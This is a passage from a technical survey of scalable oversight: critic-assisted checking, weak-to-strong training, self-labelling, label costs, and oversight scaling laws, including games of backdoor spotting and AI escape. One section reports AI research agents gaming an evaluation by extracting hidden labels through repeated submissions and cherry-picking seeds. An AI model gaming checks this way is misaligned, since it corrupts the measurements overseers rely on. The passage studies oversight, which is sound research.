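The gain in accuracy is less impressive than the saving in the validator's work. With the larger model and eight sentences, the critic's method left 3.0 wrong facts per biography instead of 3.8, but it also produced slightly fewer correct ones, 24.3 instead of 25.1. The comparison also counts only the validator's work and leaves out the critic, which is as large as the writer and needs its own training. The method may therefore not save money when each check is a cheap automatic lookup, though it looks much better when each check takes an expert ten minutes.

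Tests with the smaller model also show that the critic can't replace the validator. When the team replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its level before training. When they left the critic untrained, the share was about the same as with a trained critic (0.825 against 0.817), but partly because the writer made fewer claims. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6.

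Neither of these tests tried the simpler method of checking four facts at random. Before training, about 12 of the larger model's 34 facts were wrong, so four random checks would catch at least one error more than 80% of the time. By the end of training, about 3 of 27 were wrong, and four random checks would catch at least one error about 39% of the time. A good critic therefore helps most when errors are rare, as in the billing program.

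Biographies suit this method because each fact can be right or wrong on its own. The score ignores omissions, so a biography of Obama that left out the presidency could still get a perfect score. For programs, which are harder to divide, the critic proposed test cases instead. This method averaged less than a point higher on coding benchmarks than ordinary training on a fixed set of tests, but it used 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. A test case also runs the whole program, so a critic that proposes a cancellation on 29 February could expose the double charge even if every function looks correct when read alone.

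## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Debate, critiques and decomposition are meant to improve the supervisor's verdicts, while weak-to-strong training uses the verdicts as they are to train a model that is meant to outperform the supervisor. Nobody has to write critiques or read arguments, so it costs little more than ordinary labelling. But a developer can also combine a strong model with some labels in simpler ways, and the early experiments mostly compared the trained student with its teacher rather than with these alternatives.

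### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test in 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family that had been trained only to predict text. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For most tasks, they trained the small model on correct labels for half the data, had it label the other half, and trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels. PGR uses the small model's accuracy as the floor and this copy's accuracy as the ceiling.

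| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging grammar or answers to science questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | An extra term in the training objective (the confidence loss) |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
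| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the responses, without the preferences |

The third task, predicting preferences, is the closest to what developers need, because it is how they build the reward model for RLHF, but it had the worst results. Training on the response text added 10 to 20 points of PGR. Also stopping training at the best point, which required the correct labels, raised PGR to between 30% and 40%. Burns and colleagues could not explain why preferences were so much harder than the other tasks, and they concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new methods. They measured only how well the reward model predicted preferences and did not train an assistant against it, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant would learn to hack such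 a reward model.

### How a student can do better than its teacher

A student trained to copy its teacher can still outperform it. One reason is that the teacher's mistakes can be harder to learn than the task itself. If the labels only need to draw out an ability the student already has, the correct labels fit a pattern, while the wrong ones look like scattered exceptions. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students, even though the larger ones had more capacity to memorise them.

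More training eventually removes this advantage. With unlimited weak labels, a student that fits them perfectly reproduces its teacher, and the PGR falls to zero. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels.

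Human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's mistakes. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, including human errors, but its training doesn't teach it to imitate a small model. Its training text probably also included questions much like the test questions, which would make the right answers easier to elicit. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that both differences could make their results too optimistic. In the billing example, a student whose training text included thousands of code reviews could quickly learn a rule as simple as "approves anything tidy".

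### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss gives the student some credit for trusting itself. During training, the student outputs a probability for each example, and cross-entropy (CE) measures how far that probability is from a target. The loss is

(1 − α) × CE(student, teacher's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1)

where α sets how much the student's own answer counts. It starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

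Suppose the teacher gives the billing program a 0.7 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.2. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.7. The student's answer rounds to 0, so with α at 0.75 the target becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.18. The student can therefore keep its low estimate, even if that estimate is wrong, because the loss rewards confidence whether or not the student is right.

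With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. The rounding also requires an estimate of how many answers are correct. Burns and colleagues had balanced their data, so they set the cut-off to round half the answers up and half down. If 5% of a company's programs are faulty but its reviewers reject only 2%, a cut-off based on the reviewers' labels would round at least three in five of the faulty programs to "correct".

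### Does the student need the weak labels?

A high PGR doesn't show that the weak labels were useful, because the strong model might do as well without them. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 50%. But if the same strong model scores 78% when simply asked the question, training on the weak labels has made it worse.

In the chess experiments, the models had read many chess games in training, and some students with very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no further training. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. For the largest models, this was competitive on many tasks with training on all the correct labels. An expert can label five short questions in a few minutes, but labelling five 4,000-line programs might take a week.

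Another option is to collect correct labels only on problems easy enough for people to judge, and hope the model extends what it learns to harder ones. On the language tasks, large models trained this way often did well. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved the average score, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about the same as before training or slightly worse. A company that trains a grader only on labeled short scripts should therefore check it on at least a few long programs.

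### When a small set of good labels wins

The original experiment trained the small teacher on correct labels for half the data. Training the large model directly on those labels would probably have brought it close to the ceiling. This doesn't undermine the experiment, because the small model was standing in for a person. But a team that trains a teacher model on expert labels to label more data could instead train the large model directly on the expert labels.

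Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, propose a measure for it, the outperforming ratio:

outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained directly on the good labels / error of the strong model trained on the teacher's labels

The teacher learns from the same good labels. A ratio above 1 means going through the teacher helped. If the ratio is below 1, direct training is more accurate and takes less compute, since it skips the teacher.

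They work out the ratio for a simple kind of model that predicts a number from a fixed set of features. Suppose the student relies on s features and the teacher on w, with an overlap of o between them. There are n good labels, and the teacher labels N further examples. If the only source of error is random noise in the good labels, the errors are proportional to

- s / (n − s − 1) for direct training, and
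- (o + (w − o) × s/N) / (n − w − 1) for training on the teacher's labels.

The overlap matters because it affects whether the student learns the teacher's errors. In the paper's example, the teacher identifies a car's make by the shape of its body and the student by its logo. The teacher's mistakes about body shape are unrelated to logos, so they act as random noise in the student's training and average out over many examples. If both models use body shape, the student learns the mistakes too, and more of the teacher's labels won't remove them.

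The teacher may also have a systematic error, because its features can't fully capture the task. The table below applies the formulas to a student with 100 features, a teacher with 200, and 10,000 examples labelled by the teacher, assuming that the student's features are adequate and that the student inherits all of the teacher's systematic error. Errors are given as multiples of the noise variance. The systematic error is about 2% of that variance when the teacher has 2,000 or more good labels, and 4% when it has 400.

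| Good labels | Error with direct training | Error through the teacher, overlap 10 | Ratio | Error through the teacher, overlap 90 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.334 | 0.100 | 3.3 | 0.498 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.029 | 1.8 | 0.073 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.47 | 0.030 | 0.34 |

With little overlap, the teacher helps until there are about 4,300 good labels. After that, its systematic error outweighs the benefit of the extra data. With large overlap, direct training wins in every row, even though the student does better than its teacher in all three. Every row would count as a success under a PGR calculated from the teacher's accuracy.

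Real language models are more complicated than this, so the 4,300 is only an illustration. But Dong and colleagues found the same tendencies when they trained models to guess people's ages from photographs. The teacher helped less as the number of good labels grew, and more when its features differed from the student's or when the good labels were noisy. This suggests using weak-to-strong training where good labels are few and noisy and the teacher's features differ from the student's, so a teacher from the same model family may be a poor choice.

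### Labels the model makes itself

If a strong model already knows most of what the labels would teach it, it may be able to supply the labels too. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a way to do this without any human labels. Simply asking the model was a poor option, because the pretrained models they used often scored no better than chance even with a carefully written prompt. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, looks instead for a set of labels that fit together:

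1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the examples labelled so far.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked as correct.
4. Score the whole set. If the score rises, keep the change. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
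5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking an example that already has a label so that early mistakes can be corrected.

The score adds up the log probability of each label given all the others, multiplies the total by a constant, and subtracts the number of contradictions. The probability term rewards labels that follow a single idea. For example, a model given the label that honesty is more harmless than lying can easily predict that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. The penalty for contradictions discourages marking everything "true", which would also make each label easy to predict. When the team removed the penalty on a task that compared chatbot responses, the search almost always ended with everything marked "true".

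The algorithm needed two to four attempts per example on average. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on the resulting labels.

| Task | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Best available labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this school maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
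| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The model's own labels came within about a point of correct labels on three tasks and beat human labels on the fourth. They also beat labels from GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model. The team chose the blog task because models are far better at it than people, who were right only 60% of the time.

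Part of the win over human labels may come from noise in single judgements. One person labelled each training example, while the test used a majority vote of four. A company could reduce this noise by paying for more than one opinion per example.

In a harder test on Anthropic's own models, the team had a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built from production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so either assistant might have gained points by exploiting that model's weaknesses.

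For Claude 4 Sonnet, reward models trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat those trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 6% in accuracy, but lost to those trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs. Against 5,000 self-labelled pairs, human labels therefore start to win somewhere between 512 and 5,000. For the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, self-labelling was slightly ahead even against 5,000 human labels. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the advantage of self-labelling grew with the model's ability. The reversal seems to come from two difficult test sets, on which nearly every reward model scored close to chance but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen, Ankner and colleagues still expect self-labelling to win once models are far better than people at most tasks.

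*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why such methods can match training on correct labels. It treats them as a preference for sets of answers that the model can describe briefly as a whole, and proves that this preference is the best one when most of the data is unlabeled.

### What coherent labels can miss

Labels can be coherent and still be about the wrong thing. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with an invented reader who likes poems about the sun. The model had to pick the better poem in each pair, and the right answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A billing company has many rules like this. If its contracts treat a cancellation on 29 February as taking effect on 1 March, a model that has never seen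 the contracts can't learn that by making its labels coherent.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) used data built to be less tidy than the usual benchmarks to test methods that prompt models or read their internal activations. All of the methods did worse when the data contained another prominent feature that could be mistaken for truth. Some also did worse when one label was much more common than the other, and they were often overconfident on value questions with no agreed answer. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading features but didn't solve the problem. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic.

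The first two conditions are normal in code review. Tidiness is prominent in programs but has little to do with whether they charge people correctly, and if 95% of programs are sound, the labels are very unbalanced. A team with no correct labels could not tell if the method had learned to detect tidiness instead of correctness. A few dozen expert labels held out for testing would at least expose a large failure.

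### Using only some of the weak labels

A developer can try to keep only the good weak labels by selecting those the teacher is most confident about. Burns and colleagues found that this helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, suggest a reason. They had a model answer each maths problem ten times and kept only the problems on which its answers mostly agreed. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate but left easier problems, and past a certain point the student got worse. On one set, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell by more than half.

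To solve this, they trained the student on the filtered problems, had it answer the ones they had thrown out, kept the answers it gave consistently, and then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets. With Llama 3 8B as teacher and Llama 3 70B as student, this raised accuracy on school maths from 75.2% to 81.5% and the PGR from 7% to 121%. Filtering alone accounted for most of the gain, bringing accuracy to 80.3%. The PGR moved so far because the whole gap between teacher and ceiling was under six points. A student can pass the "ceiling" because correct labels are not always the best training material, and a strong model may learn more from worked solutions that resemble its own. The reported scores are the best across several filtering thresholds, and a developer with no correct answers would have to guess which threshold to use.

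Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead train a classifier to predict whether the strong model can answer a question, and select labels on that basis. If it probably can, they use its own answer as the label. Otherwise they use the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows accuracy when GPT-2, a model from 2019, teaches a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

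| Task | Teacher | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selected labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| Everyday reasoning about a text (CosmosQA) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

Selection did best on all three tasks, but its student still scored 10 to 21 points below the one trained on correct labels. The confidence loss, which had done well in the original experiment, left the student worse than its teacher on BoolQ. Selection also requires other datasets with known answers to train its classifier. Lang and colleagues found that the classifier carried over reasonably well from science questions to reading comprehension. A company would have to check whether a classifier trained on public coding problems can identify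 which of the company's billing programs the model can label correctly.

### Nine agents look for a better method

Researchers have tried many such variations by hand. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had used AI agents to search for variations instead. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer.

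Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training on the confident ones, a form of self-labelling, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total.

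Several of their methods combine weak labels with the student's own answers. One, which reached 0.93, shows the student each pair of responses in both orders and favours versions of the student whose answers are confident and don't depend on the order. Another, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and then weighs its label against the student's answer. A much simpler method trains the student first on the half of the data where the teacher is most confident and then, more gently, on all of it. Even this reached 0.68, so the humans' 0.23 was probably easy to beat.

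The agents never saw the correct labels for the test data, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score calculated from those labels each time. The researchers acknowledge that this made the test data more like tuning data. The search also needed correct labels. A developer with a few thousand of them could train the strong model on them directly, so the method would be worth finding only if it then worked on tasks without labels.

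The evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports how the two best methods performed on tasks the agents had not used in their search. The methods stayed the same, but their settings could be adjusted for the new tasks.

| Task | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths answers | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Checking code | 0.47 | Made the student worse |

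The 0.47 on code was still double the best result from hand tuning. The second method relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker on code than on maths.

The gain disappeared at production scale. The team applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data on which responses people find helpful, and the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the method that weighs the teacher's label against the student's view and that scored 0.78 in the search. The highest-scoring method may therefore still be untested at production scale. The researchers think they elicited the larger model's preferences poorly, because they asked it only for a one-word choice between two responses. They may be right, but this is the only trial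 on a production model, and so far it gives developers no reason to switch.

The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others repeated training with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score best, or worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of this. They detected and disqualified such entries, but no practical limit on the number of submissions stopped the tricks, and some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder test data that was meant to catch them. A reviewer for the billing company should run the code, and doing so counted as cheating here only because the experiment was about learning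 from a weak teacher.

### Asking the weak supervisor for criticism

A supervisor who can't tell whether an answer is right may still give useful feedback on it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. The comment could be as vague as a suggestion to check a boundary case. For example, a reviewer can ask whether date code handles leap years without having read the code.

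| Test | Strong model alone | After a weak critique |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following detailed instructions (IFEval) | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition maths (AIME, 60 problems) | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The maths gain is two problems out of 60, and the science gain is also small. Only the improvement in following instructions is large, and much of it may come from the revision itself. The team tested this by reusing critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, the strong model got 77.8% of tasks right at least once on its own, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with the harmful ones. Since even harmful critiques brought most of the gain, a prompt to check the instructions and try again might do nearly as well, and the comparison needs that baseline. On the science questions,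 the harmful critiques removed the benefit. The strong model got 90.4% right at least once with ordinary critiques but 83.3% with harmful ones, slightly below its result alone.

Jin and colleagues also train the strong model to answer as it would after a good critique, so that it no longer needs the critic. They keep only critiques that are rated relevant and useful under a rubric and that lead to a correct revised answer. The second condition requires a way to check the answer. A developer who can check answers automatically could use that check as the reward in RLVR, without a weak supervisor. If the only check is a reviewer's approval, the filter will keep any critique that leads to a program the reviewer likes, even if the program still double-charges on 29 February.

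## Working out when a protocol repays its cost

A model's verdict on a program can cost less than two cents, while an expert who reads the program for an hour may charge over a hundred dollars. Critiques, debates and weak labels are worth paying for only if they improve the training data or the verdict more than the same money spent elsewhere would. A developer can estimate this with a small pilot and some arithmetic.

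### Pricing a label

The price of a label has three parts:

price = model calls + (human minutes × pay per minute) + (fixed costs / number of labels)

Model calls are cheap. In the selection experiments by Arcadia Alignment, about 52,500 debater calls cost about $500, or roughly one cent each. That was at a bulk discount and with the model's reasoning turned off, so a critic that thinks before it writes will cost more. Elasky and colleagues give prices per label for all five of their model pairings, not counting the cost of writing the answer. The table shows two of the five:

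| What the judge reads | Larger Qwen pairing, code | Opus pairing, puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | $0.016 | $0.43 |
| Answer and one critique | $0.021 | $0.76 |
| Answer and its author's defence | $0.035 | $1.48 |
| Full debate | $0.059 | $1.55 |

Human time costs far more. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the researchers paid $1,973, including platform fees, for 650 screening responses from members of the public, or about $3 each. The judges they selected then took about 11 minutes per debate. Expert pay varies widely between fields, so the calculations here assume $120 an hour, or $2 a minute. At that rate, 11 minutes of an expert's time costs $22.

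An Opus critique adds $0.33 to the price of a label, the same as ten seconds of the expert's time. If the expert spends three minutes reading it, that time costs $6, or 18 times as much as the critique itself.

Fixed costs matter most for small projects. Two weeks of engineering at the same hourly rate costs $9,600, which adds $9.60 to each of 1,000 labels but about one cent to each of a million. If the labels are used as training rewards, the price should also include the cost of any extra training steps, which made up a large part of the cost of debate in the DeepMind experiment.

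### Comparing labels of unequal quality

Suppose a judge labels correct programs +1 and faulty ones −1, but mislabels a random share e of each kind. The average label for a correct program is (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e, and for a faulty program it is −(1 − 2e). The mistakes shrink the difference that the model needs to learn to 1 − 2e times its original size, while individual labels still vary about as much as before.

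Averaging N labels reduces random variation by a factor of √N, so a developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to make the smaller difference equally clear. The value of one label is therefore proportional to (1 − 2e)².

A judge with 80% accuracy has an e of 0.2, so each label is worth 0.36 of a perfect one. At 70% accuracy, a label is worth 0.16. A protocol that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% therefore makes each label worth 2.25 times as much, and is worth buying if its labels cost up to 2.25 times as much. A judge who guesses has an e of 0.5, so those labels are worth nothing.

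This exchange rate applies to learning a faint pattern from many examples. It overstates the value of weak labels when the aim is to judge one particular program correctly. A majority of three independent judges with 70% accuracy is right 78.4% of the time, slightly less often than one judge with 80% accuracy.

The table applies the formula to the error rates that Elasky and colleagues measured. The last two columns compare a label made with one critique to a label made from the answer alone.

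| Pairing | Error, answer only | Error, one critique | Value of the label | Price of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 37.0% | 20.0% | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Gemini | 24.2% | 9.2% | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 21.7% | 11.3% | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 22.6% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| gpt-oss | 16.7% | 18.0% | 0.9 times | 1.7 times (by tokens) |

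The critique repays its cost on the first three pairings, though only narrowly for Gemini. It falls just short on the smaller Qwen pairing, but these prices leave out the cost of writing the answers. With better labels, a developer needs fewer answers, so the critique is worth buying there too if each answer costs more than about half a cent to write. Full debate is poor value on every pairing, because it makes a label at most about 7% more valuable than a single critique does and costs 1.7 to 3.8 times as much.

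Fixed costs can still change the decision. With the larger Qwen pairing, each critiqued label saves a little under one cent compared with buying the same information as plain labels, so a $9,600 engineering bill would take about 1.1 million labels to repay. With Opus, each critiqued label saves about $1.53, and repaying the same bill would take about 6,300 labels.

Using the critic's own verdict is cheaper still. The larger Qwen critic was wrong on 10.7% of programs, about as often as the judge who had read its critique. The judge, who mostly follows the critic, accounts for 1.6 cents of the price of a label, and the critic adds only half a cent. If the critic costs roughly that much alone, its verdict costs about a quarter as much as a label that uses both.

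Real errors are rarely symmetric. Without a critique, the larger Qwen judge wrongly approved 17.0% of all programs and wrongly rejected 4.7%. When errors are asymmetric, a developer can replace 1 − 2e with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which equals 1 − 2e when the errors are symmetric and half the answers are correct. For this judge, a critique raises the squared MCC from about 0.14 to 0.49, which makes the label about 3.6 times as valuable, rather than the 1.9 times estimated with 1 − 2e. Using the MCC doesn't change which of the five pairings gain enough to cover the price.

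### Errors that more labels don't remove

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. More labels reduce random error, but not errors the labels share. If a reviewer never checks dates, they will approve the 29 February bug wherever it occurs, and buying a thousand more of their labels won't help.

The formula also leaves out reward hacking. If a judge always misses a bug that appears in 1% of today's programs, the formula counts this as a 1% error rate, which hardly reduces the value of a label. But training on those labels can make the bug far more common.

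Hiring several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If k judges are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. By the formula, even an unlimited number of judges this correlated would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Nine verdicts cost nine times as much as one, so most of the money was spent on redundant verdicts.

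In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random seed used for training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces the correlation but leaves the judges far from independent. Ignoring this correlation can also make a result look statistically significant when it isn't. One set of 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, when the test counted every vote as independent, but only 1.52 when it counted each pair once.

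The overlap may be larger still on forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters on other questions. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

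### Finding the crossover in budget

Adding cheap labels stops helping once the only errors left are ones the labels share, so which labels to buy depends on the budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained Llama 3 8B to do yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, first with weak labels from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, then with correct labels.

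In the experiment, a good label costs $1 and a weak one costs $0.10. These dollars are fictitious, and each one stands for the real price of a good label. If a good label from an expert costs $100, a budget of $257 in the experiment corresponds to $25,700.

The table shows the method with the highest average accuracy over three tasks at each budget. The last column is calculated from the share of labels, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

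| Budget | Best method | Accuracy | Share of labels that are weak | Share of money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | A few labelled examples in the prompt, no training | 58% | All | All |
| $17 | Training, with two examples in each prompt | 63% | All | All |
| $65 | Training, with two examples in each prompt | 75% | All | All |
| $257 | Training, with good labels for the examples the model is least sure of | 79% | About 90% | About half |
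| $1,025 | Training, with two examples in each prompt | 84% | About 30% | About 4% |
| $4,097 | Training, with two examples in each prompt | 88% | None | None |

The last two columns differ a lot because a weak label costs a tenth as much as a good one. For $257, a mix with 90% weak labels contains about 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, and the two groups cost roughly the same. Mallen and Belrose round the share of weak labels to the nearest tenth, so weak labels could account for anywhere from a third to two thirds of the money spent.

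With the smallest budgets, a developer can't afford enough good labels to train on, so it does better to buy many weak ones. With a medium budget, it does best to train the model on weak labels until it has learned most of what it can from them, then use good labels to correct some of its errors. With a large budget, the developer can buy enough good labels to finish training, and adding weak ones makes the model worse.

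The noise formula alone would not predict the last stage. In another of their tests, the weak labels were 70.2% accurate, which by the formula makes each worth 0.16 of a perfect label. Ten of them cost as much as one good label and should be worth 1.6 times as much at any budget. They most likely lose this advantage because the weak model makes consistent mistakes, which more of its labels can't correct.

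Stronger models seem to need fewer good labels. On a set of general knowledge questions, 1,024 good labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's training service may differ from their set-up. If the trend holds, the crossover will move towards smaller budgets as models improve, favouring a few excellent labels over many mediocre ones. The crossover also depends on how good the model's own labels are, since those are nearly free.

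The prices in the experiment leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model. At $1 each, these would have cost almost twice the largest budget, and a team that trains its own weak labeller would have to pay for them. The experiment also covers only yes-or-no tasks, and its benchmarks were not reliable enough to study accuracy above 99%.

To apply this to a protocol, a developer can replace the weak labels with labels from a critic and judge. At the planned budget, they would train one model on protocol labels only, another on expert labels only, and a third on a mix that splits the budget evenly between the two, then compare all three on expert labels held back for testing. If the even split wins, the developer can test a few nearby mixes to find roughly the best one.

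### Finding the crossover in capability

A protocol that isn't worth its price today may become worth it as models outgrow their judges. To measure how oversight changes with ability, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings, the system that chess players use:

1. Have each model oversee every other model in a game, and record how often the overseer wins.
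2. Give each model two ratings, one as overseer and one as the model under oversight, chosen to fit those results as closely as possible.
3. Plot both ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.
4. Fit a line to each plot. The line may be flat at the low end, where models can't play the game, and at the high end, where they can't improve.

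If the overseer's rating is E₁ and the other model's rating is E₂, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the two sides have equal ratings, and about 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. The lines in step 4 show how quickly each side improves as models become more capable.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | As models get more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
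|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay about the same | 9.4% |

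At this gap, debate's estimated 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin, which suggests that the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. Debate's rate is higher than those of the other games, but a random player almost never wins those.

These figures already assume the best available arrangement, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in the game, and a model with 400 more points of general ability than the first overseer evades oversight exactly as well as that overseer provides it. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. With a model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, all of them succeed 56% of the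 time, because there are more chances to fail.

The 400-point gap also lies outside the data. The tested models ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates depend on the fitted lines staying straight over a wider gap. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one of these, BoolQ, more capable judges were hardly any better. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at producing a backdoor that worked at all, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot, which makes the trend there less worrying. The models were also told to deceive, and their behavior may be a poor guide to that of a model with its own reasons to deceive.

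Engels and colleagues did not rate the same judges without a debate, so the results can't show where debate overtakes direct judging. A developer who wants to know this needs a line for each procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge makes 10% errors with or without a critique when judging a model of equal ability. Each 100 points of gap then adds five percentage points of error without a critique and three with one. If the critique makes a label 1.3 times as expensive, the crossover is just above 200 points:

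| Gap | Error without a critique | Error with a critique | Value of the label with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 times |
| 100 | 15% | 13% | 1.1 times |
| 200 | 20% | 16% | 1.3 times |
| 300 | 25% | 19% | 1.5 times |

A real pilot would need at least three gaps, and preferably some older models that the developer can still run. Its conclusions should not extend beyond the largest gap tested, because a straight line through three points is weak evidence about a fourth, especially if the judge and critic start to make the same mistakes as both improve.

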